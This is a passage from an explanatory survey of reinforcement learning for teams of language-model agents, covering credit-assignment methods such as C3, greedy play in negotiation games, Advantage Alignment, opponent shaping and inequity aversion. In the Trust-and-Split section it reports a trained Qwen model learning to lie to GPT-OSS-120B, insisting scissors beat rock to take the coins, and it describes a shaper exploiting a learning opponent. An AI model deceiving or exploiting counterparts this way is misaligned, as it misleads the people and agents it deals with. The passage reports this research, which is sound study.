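The earlier planner's good plans lead to success 60% of the time and its poor plans 20% of the time. Measured against the average success rate of 0.4, the plans' credits are +0.2 and −0.2. If the solver succeeds half the time without a plan, comparing each plan with no plan gives credits of +0.1 and −0.3. If the solver always fails without a plan, the credits are +0.6 and +0.2, so even a poor plan looks useful.

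The good plan still ranks higher, but all the planner's credits shift by the same amount, and extra rollouts don't reduce the shift. Another agent's credits may shift by a different amount, which makes comparisons between agents unfair. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CCPO's comparison can be biased when agents' contributions interact strongly.

Chen and colleagues measured this shift for the opening message of a three-agent team on 150 mathematics problems. On 52 of them, the message had an above-average influence on the final answer and its alternatives differed in estimated value. The average size of the shift on these 52 problems was 0.20 on a reward scale of 0 to 1, though some of that is sampling error. Some shifts were positive and others negative, so the mean was only +0.02.

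The shift does no harm if training compares only messages written from the same context, because subtracting the group's average cancels the shift. Removal is the right comparison for deciding whether an agent is worth having.

Removing a message can also reveal value that checking its answer would miss. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, had a model combine five proposed solutions, then ran it again with one of them missing. In one materials science problem, all five proposals had the wrong answer, but the model was right in 13 of 40 attempts. It was right in 0 of 20 without a proposal that contained a correct formula but a wrong final number, and in 19 of 20 without one of the other proposals.

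Luck does not explain all such cases. Of 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed helpful, 34 passed a test with new runs. Yang and colleagues expected at most about 21 to pass by chance. The evidence was weaker when they left out one of their five benchmarks.

### Is re-running better than prediction?

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a trained critic using a team of two Qwen3-4B models. A Reasoner wrote a plan for a mathematics problem, and an Actor solved the problem. They collected 500 sets of four alternative plans, with four continuations per plan. They trained the critic on 400 of these sets to predict a plan's value from its text, and kept the other 100 for testing.

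The reference was the average score of 16 new continuations per plan. C3 ranked the plans using its own four continuations, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.29 for the critic. (A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.) A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with the reference, so C3 was close to the highest correlation that such a noisy reference allows.

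The critic was a small text encoder trained on 1,600 plans, so a larger model might predict much better. But training the critic on four times as many rollouts didn't close the gap. The critic also takes far less compute to use, since it needs no continuations to score a new plan, whereas C3 used 16 for each set of four plans.

### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues then trained the pair with C3, with MAGRPO and with MAPPO, an older method that uses a central critic. Each method had eight rollouts per problem. C3 arranged its rollouts as a tree, with two plans and four solutions to each plan. The scores below are averages over five training runs.

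| Solved (%), 512-token limit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3's lead over MAGRPO on MATH500 is far too large to be due to chance (the 95% interval is 7.5 to 9.1 points), but the differences on the other three benchmarks could be.

However, much of C3's large lead may come from teaching the agents to finish each message within the 512-token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained pair already scored 88.5% on MATH500, above every trained team in the table, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Its clearest gain with the longer limit was on AMC 2023, from 75.8% to 81.1%, compared with 78.3% for MAPPO. Each of these results comes from a single training run. MAGRPO was unstable in this setting and ended at 1.9% on MATH500, after reaching 89.0% earlier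 in training.

C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO with the longer limit (120.0 million against 191.9 million), because its tree of two plans and eight solutions has 10 messages, while eight separate runs of two agents have 16.

These results come from two agents with 4 billion parameters each, on tasks with answers that a program can check. Chen and colleagues also trained a three-agent team, and C3 again scored highest on MATH500. They didn't compare C3 in training with other methods that assign individual credit, such as CCPO, SHARP or AT-GRPO.

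### Why an early message is hard to value

For a given set of alternatives, the random error in C3's advantage has a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B_u (n-1)}$$

B_u is the total number of continuations at that message, n × c, and σ² is the variance of the reward when the team continues repeatedly from one alternative. In the example with three plans, B_u is 12. If each plan has about an even chance of success, σ² is 0.25 and the variance of the estimated advantage is 0.094, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. Plan B's advantage of +0.125 is therefore almost no evidence that it is better than the other plans, and even plan A's +0.50 could be luck.

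The formula for the noise doesn't include the number of agents. Chen and colleagues compared its predictions with the noise measured in six teams with 2 to 10 messages per run, and the measured variance was always between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. However, the difference that C3 is meant to detect is smaller in longer chains.

To measure reliability at the opening message, they split each alternative's four continuations into two pairs, ranked the alternatives with each pair, and correlated the two rankings. In the table, signal is the variance of the alternatives' true values, and noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

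| Team | Signal | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The first agent in the ten-agent chain, the Reader, restates the problem. Its alternative restatements barely differ in value, probably because most are adequate and nine other agents still have to work on the problem.

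The expected reliability is S/(S + 2N), where S is the signal and N the noise. This gives 0.077/0.123, or 0.63, for the two-agent chain and 0.003/0.101, or 0.03, for the ten-agent chain. The ten-agent chain would need roughly 50 times as many continuations, or about 200 per alternative, to match the two-agent chain's reliability.

If all the openings are about equally good, there is little credit to assign, so the low reliability isn't itself a failure. But training would still give the Reader advantages that are almost entirely random. Chen and colleagues measured only the opening message. Later messages in the same chain, such as a solver's calculations, may be easier to value.

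A study of a single agent also found that small effects are hard to rank. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, re-ran 172 decisions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with two independent sets of 16 continuations per action. The two sets' estimates of how much each decision mattered had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings of the decisions had a correlation of only 0.33. This suggests the estimates agreed on the few decisions with large effects but not on the order of the rest. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

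### How the budget thins out

Suppose a developer can run eight continuations per problem and divides them evenly among the messages. With one continuation per alternative, two messages can have four alternatives each, and four messages can have only two each. With five or more messages, the average falls below two, so at least some messages have no second alternative to compare.

Keeping four alternatives and four continuations for every message avoids this, but the cost rises quickly because each continuation re-runs all the later agents. In a chain of K agents, the first message has K − 1 messages after it, the second has K − 2, and so on. If no continuations are shared, the total number of new messages is

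$$nK + nc\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

For two agents this is 8 + 16 = 24 messages, and for ten it is 40 + 720 = 760, so five times as many agents need about 32 times as many messages. Zhang's survey of orchestration also lists as C3's main limitation that it needs more computation as runs get longer and include more messages. If the 64-turn software repair runs mentioned earlier used the same settings, valuing every turn would take about 32,500 new turns, or about 500 times as many as the original run.

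### Re-running only some decisions

Two methods for single agents reduce the computation needed by choosing which decisions to re-run. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model judge to compare successful and failed runs of a task and pick up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference. The software then runs eight continuations from just before those turns and eight from just after, and the rise in the success rate becomes extra credit. An agent can't earn this credit just by impressing the judge, because the size of the credit depends on whether the task succeeds.

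With a 4B model, the method averaged 64.4% on household tasks, online shopping and question answering, compared with 60.1% for GRPO. It generated 2% to 17% more tokens. Giving GRPO the same number of extra rollouts didn't help (59.8%), and neither did picking the turns at random (59.7%). One weakness is that the method ignores negative estimates, so useless turns gain credit whenever their estimates are positive by chance.

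Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, predict the credit of every decision and re-run a random subset to correct the predictions. A decision that isn't re-run keeps its predicted credit, d. If the software re-runs it with probability q and measures a difference D, the credit becomes

$$d + \frac{D - d}{q}$$

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true difference is 1 and the software re-runs a quarter of such decisions. The re-run decisions get a credit of 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4 and the rest get 0.2, so the average credit is 1. The credit is right on average even if the predictions are poor, but individual corrections can be very large.

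Their experiments also test a version of C3 adapted to a single agent that searches for evidence and answers questions, which is the closest thing to an outside replication of C3. Success required both the right answer and all the supporting evidence. Each method could generate up to 100 million tokens in training, including continuations, and scores are averaged over eight training runs.

| Success (%) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
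|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 29.5 | 48.1 |
| C3, adapted | 55.8 | 35.9 | 52.4 |
| Predicting and re-running a subset | 56.7 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

C3 beat GRPO by 4.3 to 6.5 points, so re-running also helped outside Chen and colleagues' own experiments. The newer method did about as well as C3, though C3 scored higher at the highest computing budget compared on MuSiQue. These tests don't show whether C3's results hold for other teams.

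*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces the noise in each comparison instead. It uses the same random draws in the original run and the alternative, so luck that affects both equally cancels out. The method requires tools that return the same result for the same call, or stored copies of their results.

### Tools, websites and imperfect resets

Even without tools, feeding a model its earlier text doesn't restore its internal state exactly, because rounding depends on how the computer groups the calculations. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this by swapping single tokens at points where a model was nearly undecided. In the main experiment, re-feeding the text changed the sign of the credit (positive, negative or zero) in 34% of cases. Repeating an identical calculation changed it in 15%. The errors averaged close to zero, and software that fixes the order of the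 calculations eliminated them.

This should matter less for C3, which averages over several continuations and replaces whole messages. In a team, the next agent reads its teammate's message as new text anyway.

Tools create a bigger problem because a coding agent changes files, and restoring the conversation without the files leaves the agent in a situation that never existed. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) studied what happens when a different model takes over partway through a software repair. Rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment reproduced 707 of 708 starting points, judged by whether each command returned the same success or error code. Matching codes don't guarantee identical output.

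Reusing the recorded tool results would save running the tools again, but it fails because a different agent soon takes actions that the recording doesn't cover. When the new model took over early, about three-quarters of runs differed at the next action, and only 3% to 8% of the recorded situations still applied. A replaced message could cause the same problem whenever it changes what later agents do, so C3 would have to run the tools again too.

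A live website is harder still, because a developer can't restore someone else's server. Meng and colleagues used a local search service that they could reset, and they warn that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a reproducible emulator. A team that books flights or sends emails would have to train on a copy of the booking site or mail server, and the accuracy of its credit would be limited by how closely the copy matched the original.

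## What does reinforcement learning do to language models with separate interests?

Credit assignment divides a shared result among the agents that produced it. Two agents negotiating a price for different owners have no shared result to divide, because each owner wants to reward its own agent for its own outcome. In the games Cleanup and Harvest, individual rewards led small neural networks to ruin the group's food supply. Language models might behave better, since they learn from human writing and often cooperate before they are trained on individual rewards.

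In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether that tendency survives reinforcement learning and found that in most cases it didn't last long.

### Three games for two players

Each game lasts ten rounds. The first is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompts call the actions A and B and never name the game, so a model can't simply recall the textbook advice.

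In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players state at the same time how many of each they want.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, has ten coins and adds a conversation. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player then sends the other one message, which may be a lie, before they make their claims. The game reveals both hands and both claims before the next round, so a player can punish a lie.

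In both splitting games, player a receives

$$q_a = \frac{q \, p_a}{\max(q,\; p_a + p_b)}$$

where q is the number of items available and p_a and p_b are the two claims. Players get what they asked for if the claims fit within the supply. Otherwise they share the items in proportion to their claims.

Suppose A has the winning hand in Trust-and-Split and claims all ten coins. If B claims none, A earns 100 and B earns 0. If B also claims ten, each gets five coins, so A earns 50 and B earns 5. Claiming ten coins therefore reduces A's earnings by ten times what B gains. If the players hold the winning hand equally often, each averages 50 per round when the player with the losing hand always claims none and the other claims all ten, and 27.5 when both always claim all ten.

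### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Piche and colleagues rewarded each player for its own payoff, using a version of GRPO adapted to long games. The software starts several games from the same random seed so that luck with hands or item values doesn't affect the comparison. A player's advantage in a round is its payoff from that round on, minus the average in the other games from that seed. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and played against copies of themselves.

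Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the greedy level and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before their payoffs collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started badly and moved directly to greedy play. The trained players claimed every item, including those worth more to the other player.

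The likely reason is that a greedy claim raises a player's payoff immediately. Giving way can raise it over ten rounds, but only if the other player rewards generosity and punishes greed. Early in training the other player doesn't do this reliably, so the model earns above-average payoffs in its greedier games, and the update reinforces greedy play.

In Trust-and-Split, the trained players told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, since their partners claimed everything regardless of what they were told. Lying did help against a partner that took messages into account. When Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, the Qwen model began exploiting it after about 50 training steps. When it held scissors against rock, it would insist that scissors beat rock and that it should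 therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. Both opponents were set to low reasoning effort and are well behind current models, so the experiment doesn't show that a current model would be deceived in the same way.

### Team reward gives no defence against greedy players

A team reward removes the dilemma, as it did for the two agents sharing a chore. Piche and colleagues trained a second set of players on the sum of both payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, these players averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum of 50. They averaged 17.5 against the greedy players, who averaged 50.6.

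The players didn't fight back because they were trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. When a player has the losing hand and its partner claims everything, giving way makes the total 100, while claiming everything too makes it 55. The summed reward therefore favours giving way in that round, whether the partner was fair or greedy in the round before. Retaliation could raise the total only by making the partner more generous later, which never happens with a partner that always claims everything. The players also trained only with copies of themselves, so they had never met a greedy partner. But adding greedy partners to the training wouldn't have helped much, because the reward would still have favoured giving in to them.

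The trained players did even worse than this argument predicts. A player that gave way only when it held the losing hand would average at least 25 against a greedy partner. The trained players averaged 17.5, so they sometimes claimed fewer than ten coins even with the winning hand, perhaps because they misread messages from an unfamiliar partner.

The same weakness had appeared in small networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* that negotiators trained on summed rewards did well with each other but lost to negotiators trained on their own payoffs. This matters a great deal for an agent that buys, sells or bargains with strangers, but hardly at all for one developer's team that never deals with outsiders. For such a team, a score of 49.9 is hard to improve on.

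### Advantage Alignment

A better strategy for dealing with strangers is to cooperate as long as the other side does. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known version is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues devised for small networks, changes the training signal so that players learn something similar. The signal for player 1 in round t is

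$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta \gamma \, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1$$

A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages. The sum is over player 1's advantages in earlier rounds, and γ, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The coefficient β scales the whole extra term, so setting it to zero leaves only the ordinary advantage.

If player 1 has done well so far, the sum is positive, and the extra term reinforces actions that help player 2. If player 1 has done badly, the sum is negative, and the term reinforces actions that hurt player 2. For example, let β be 1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose player 1's advantage was +1 in the only earlier round. If giving way now has an advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and +2 for player 2, the signal for giving way is −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = +1.12.

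| Player 1's training signal | After a gain of 1 | After a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way | +1.12 | −2.12 |
| Claiming everything | −1.12 | +2.12 |

The ordinary advantage would have favoured claiming everything in both cases.

The Advantage Alignment formula assumes that the other player picks an action more often the more that action is worth to it. Player 1 can then influence player 2's choices by changing how much player 2's actions earn. An earlier method, LOLA, pursued the same idea by simulating the other player's next learning step. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment needs only advantages that the software already calculates. A training run in Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on one GPU, the same as ordinary training.

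The method needs the other player's advantages during training, and a rival company is unlikely to share them. Training against copies of the same model avoids this problem because the developer sets the rewards for both sides. Once trained, the player uses only the information available to it in the game. The developer still has to guess the goals of real counterparts.

### How well it works

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds per game. Each player faced earlier versions of itself in about half its games. The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

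| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

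The players lost only slightly to greedy opponents and did much better when paired with each other than greedy players did. They also took some advantage of the unconditional cooperators in the last row, so they don't cooperate purely out of goodwill. The pattern was the same in Split No-Comm, where the players averaged 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. They lost to greedy players 82.0 to 86.5, while players that always cooperated lost 68.3 to 141.7.

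The average of 41.6 in Trust-and-Split covers eight seeds, two of which became greedy. If those two earned the greedy payoff of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. A developer would therefore have to train several players and test each one before using it. The failed runs also began producing badly formatted text, so part of the problem may be general training instability rather than the incentive.

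Tests with three seeds each show that the extra term is needed. Without it, all the players became greedy in all three games, even though they still practised against earlier versions of themselves. Removing that practice cut payoffs in Split No-Comm from 111.4 to 82.7. In Trust-and-Split, removing the comparison between games from the same seed cut payoffs from 41.3 to 27.0.

The most convincing test trained a new player, rewarded only for its own payoff, against a fixed Advantage Alignment player. The same setup had exposed a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B. The new player didn't find a way to exploit its opponent and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it more.

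The method has worked only with Qwen2.5 models so far. When Piche and colleagues applied the same prompt and settings to Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They didn't adjust the settings for Olmo, so the failure may be fixable. If the setting β is too large, players can learn to lower their own payoffs, because the product of two negative advantages counts in their favour. The researchers used a different β for each game, from 0.5 to 2.

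### Steering an opponent that is still learning

Advantage Alignment adjusts the credit for each round of a game. ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), instead lets one player learn from how its opponent changes over several games. The two players meet for five games of 20 rounds. The opponent updates its weights after every game to increase its own payoff. The other player, the shaper, updates only after all five games, and its reward is its total payoff across them. Its prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, so it can tell how the opponent's behaviour is changing. It can therefore learn to accept a lower payoff now if that teaches the opponent a habit the shaper can use later.

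Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B that chose their moves with a single token. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation paid each player 3 and mutual defection paid each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Two ordinary learners learned to defect and earned 1 each. A shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. Training left the opponent worse off than always defecting, which would have guaranteed it at least 1. The shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. Giving an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes so far in the current game didn't produce this effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

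The same method can produce cooperation if the shaper gains from it. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but each risks being the only one to cooperate, both players' payoffs rose from 1.30 to 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3 to 6. The opponent's payoff for each outcome stayed the same, but it learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 instead of 1.

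They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs. But this moved the game's equilibrium (the outcome in which neither player gains by changing only its own move) to the shaper cooperating and the opponent defecting. As with the coins, a shaper with a summed reward has a reason to let itself be exploited, because against a defector the payoffs total 4 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects.

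A shaper of this kind is dangerous only to an agent that keeps learning from its encounters. Most deployed models have fixed weights, so the attack on GPT-OSS-120B, in which only the attacker learned, is a greater concern for their owners. It is also unclear how well ShapeLLM would work on larger models that can talk before they move.

### Moral rewards

Another approach is to reward a model for following a moral principle. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) was an early example, and compared four rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The selfish reward was the player's own payoff, the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, and the deontological reward penalised defecting against a player that had just cooperated. The fourth combined this penalty with the player's own payoff.

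Moral rewards could make a model unlearn selfish play from earlier training, and some of what the models learned carried over to other simple games. But the utilitarian model cooperated no matter what the other player did. Its reward is a team reward, so it has the same weakness as the summed-reward players in Trust-and-Split. The rule against betraying cooperators avoids this weakness because it allows a player to defect against a defector. Combining the rule with the player's own payoff also gives the player a reason to retaliate. A developer has to write such a rule for each situation, though, and defection is much harder to define in a long negotiation than in a game with two moves.

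*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which examines models in dilemmas with a moral side, also notes, drawing on earlier research, that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

Later work has mostly changed the training method or the kind of decision. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The examples were the best moves calculated for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO to train models to decide according to a chosen moral theory. Utilitarian and deontological training carried over to unfamiliar cases, but training in virtue ethics was less successful. Neither paper tests what happens when another agent learns to exploit the model's principles.

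### From two players to a larger group

With two players, it is obvious whom to punish. Advantage Alignment has a version for any number of players, which Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, write as

$$A_t^{*,i} = A_t^i + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^i \Big) A_t^j$$

The inner sum adds up player i's own past gains and losses, regardless of who caused them, so it is the same for every other player j. If one greedy agent in a team of five causes player i a loss, the formula favours actions that hurt all four of the others, including the three that cooperated. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, although a trained model could still learn to.

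Small networks have nevertheless coped with larger groups. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a seven-player version of the apple-harvesting game, with five trained agents and two that overharvested. Their best agents scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and no other method scored above 0.94. In the newer paper, the agents were companies and investors in a simulated economy threatened by climate change. Agents trained on summed rewards failed to find the best joint policy once there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because each agent's effect on the total became too hard to detect. A summed reward may therefore fail in a larger group even when nobody tries to exploit it. Advantage Alignment kept working with up to ten agents.

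These results may not carry over to language models. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues attribute part of the method's success to an error early in training, when the critic that predicts payoffs lags behind the improving agents and underestimates their payoffs. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, so the formula temporarily acts like a summed reward. The version for language models has no critic and instead compares each game with others from the same seed, so advantages average zero from the start and this push towards cooperation is missing. The models' own initial tendency to cooperate might take its place, but nobody has tested this in a larger group.

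Studies of reinforcement learning in larger groups have so far not given each agent fully separate interests. The nine-player Werewolf games of Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had two opposing sides, and everyone on a side won or lost together.

There is more evidence on how models behave in group dilemmas they haven't been trained on. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after supervised fine-tuning (learning to copy example answers), and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of a model played seven games, several with three or more players, for 200 rounds. In a game where each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others, the pretrained models helped about 54% of the time, the fine-tuned ones 13–16% and the final ones 9–12%.

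Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, since most of the fall in cooperation had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained models may not have been especially cooperative either. Their cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54% however much good the help did, which is consistent with choosing almost at random. Showing players the last 40 rounds instead of the last two also lowered cooperation, by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 in the fine-tuned ones and 11 in the final ones, averaged over six of the games. Agents in a long-running team with a shared message board have a similarly long record to read.

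Other tests without training had more favourable results. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), prompted models tended to cooperate when they knew that a game had several rounds and that one player's gain wasn't another's loss. However, one of the two games was a market in which rival firms choose how much to produce. Firms that cooperate there restrict supply and raise prices, which benefits their owners and harms their customers. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that models that cooperate more in games also make better scientific teams. That helps a developer choose models for a team, but it doesn't show that training a model to cooperate in a game would improve its work.

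Even a reliable training method would protect a mixed group only if enough owners used it, and an owner could earn more by training a model to exploit the others. *CoopEval* (2026) therefore changes the rules of the game instead of the models. It tests four kinds of mechanism meant to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players.

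## Is inequity aversion useful in teams of language models?

Another way to make self-interested agents cooperate is to reward each one partly for how its result compares with the others'. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed such a rule in 1999 to explain why people share money and turn down unfair offers. In a group of N agents with rewards r₁ to r_N, agent i's utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

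The first sum covers the agents that earned more than agent i, and α (envy) sets how much their lead reduces agent i's utility. The second covers the agents that earned less, and β (guilt) sets how much being ahead of them reduces that utility. In a learning agent, envy and guilt are just names for these two penalties, and training uses the utility in place of the reward.

Suppose three agents earn 10, 6 and 2, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. The middle agent earns 4 less than one agent and 4 more than the other, so its utility is 6 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5. The top agent's utility is 8.5 and the bottom agent's is −1.

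### What envy and guilt do to a dilemma

In the shared chore described earlier, a lone shirker gets 4 and a lone helper gets 0. The table uses an α of 0.45 and a β of 0.54, roughly the values that Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) fitted to the choices of Google's Gemma-7B in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*.

| A's utility | B helps | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 3 | −1.8 |
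| **A shirks** | 1.84 | 1 |

Guilt removes the greed from the game, so A now does better by helping if B helps. This requires a β above 0.25, so that 4 − 4β is less than 3. But A still does better by shirking if B shirks, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt.

Envy makes this remaining problem worse. With guilt alone, A should help if it thinks B is at least 46% likely to help. Adding envy raises that threshold to 71%, because it lowers the payoff for being the only helper. Envy is useful only if an agent can reduce the others' lead, such as by punishing them.

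### Guilt and envy among the apples

The formula needs a change before it works in a long game, because agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment. An agent that eats an apple now would look greedy next to one that ate two steps ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade with time:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\,\text{ahead}_i^t$$

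The "behind" term adds up how far agent i's running total is below that of each agent with a higher total, and the "ahead" term adds up how far it is above that of each agent with a lower one. Both sums are divided by N − 1, as before.

The product γλ, which is below 1, sets how fast old rewards fade. If it is 0.9, an apple eaten two steps ago still counts as 0.81, so the gap between the agent that ate it and an agent that eats one now is only 0.19. Every agent can see all the running totals.

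In these games, selfish acts bring reward immediately but do their damage later, which makes the damage hard to learn from. Guilt adds an immediate penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that stays in the apple field while others clean gets ahead of them and loses reward right away. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean, since that grows apples for the others. Even a small β adds up, because the penalty recurs at every step while the agent is ahead. The best settings in the paper were 0.05 for β and 5 for α.

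Envious agents discourage overeating by using the fining beam. Suppose that, in a group of five, one agent is 10 points ahead of an envious agent and the other three are behind the envious agent. With α at 5, the lead lowers the envious agent's reward by 12.5 at each step, so losing 1 point to fine the leader 50 is well worth it. The greedy agent then loses reward as soon as it overeats, long before the apples run out.

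Each penalty worked in only one of the two games. In Cleanup, two agents in each group of five guilty agents came to do most of the cleaning, and the group's return rose sharply. But nearly all the agents had to be guilty, since a few guilty ones ended up cleaning for the rest. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the others from stripping the trees, although the group lost a lot of reward to fines. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

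Hughes and colleagues then delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both games. Language models may have the same problem, because their training often relies on one score at the end of a run, and a penalty computed from that score arrives just as late.

Inequity aversion also ignores how much the group earns, so five agents with no apples incur no penalty. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) gave each agent a direct share in the others' rewards as well as a preference for equality. In Cleanup and Harvest, their agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents, and their rewards were more equal.

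### Why the penalty vanishes under a team reward

Most of the language model teams described so far receive a team reward. If every agent gets the same reward R, every difference in the formula is R − R = 0, and the utility is

$$U_i = R - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\cdot 0 - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\cdot 0 = R$$

No choice of α or β changes anything, so adding inequity aversion to a system such as MAGRPO would have no effect at all.

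Inequity aversion does have an effect in systems that add a score for each agent's own job, as AT-GRPO does. Suppose the team reward is 0.5, the coder's own score is 0.6 and the tester's is 0.9, for totals of 1.1 and 1.4. Both agents get the same team reward, so the gap of 0.3 comes entirely from their own scores. Guilt would make good testing slightly less rewarding for the tester. It would also give the tester a reason to help the coder, but the team reward already does that.

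Inequity aversion could matter more when agents have individual rewards, for example when they bargain for different owners or compete for a shared computing budget. Reinforcement learning on individual payoffs made models greedy in such games, and inequity aversion might reduce that greed.

### Equal rewards for unequal jobs

Agents in a team usually have different roles, which makes equal reward a bad measure of fair play. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, the betrayer serves only those five years and the partner serves three. Comparing their total sentences would wrongly suggest that the betrayer was the one treated unfairly.

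A test of this problem used a version of Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 1.5 points per apple and five 0.5. With standard inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind and incurred such heavy penalties that they stopped moving, which left the apples to the high earners. Under a related method that rewards agents for keeping a target ratio between their own rewards and everyone else's, the low earners specifically attacked the high earners, because that narrowed the gap.

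Their solution is to compare how well each agent has done relative to its own range:

$$\text{relative standing} = \frac{\text{current total} - \text{lowest total}}{\text{highest total} - \text{lowest total}}$$

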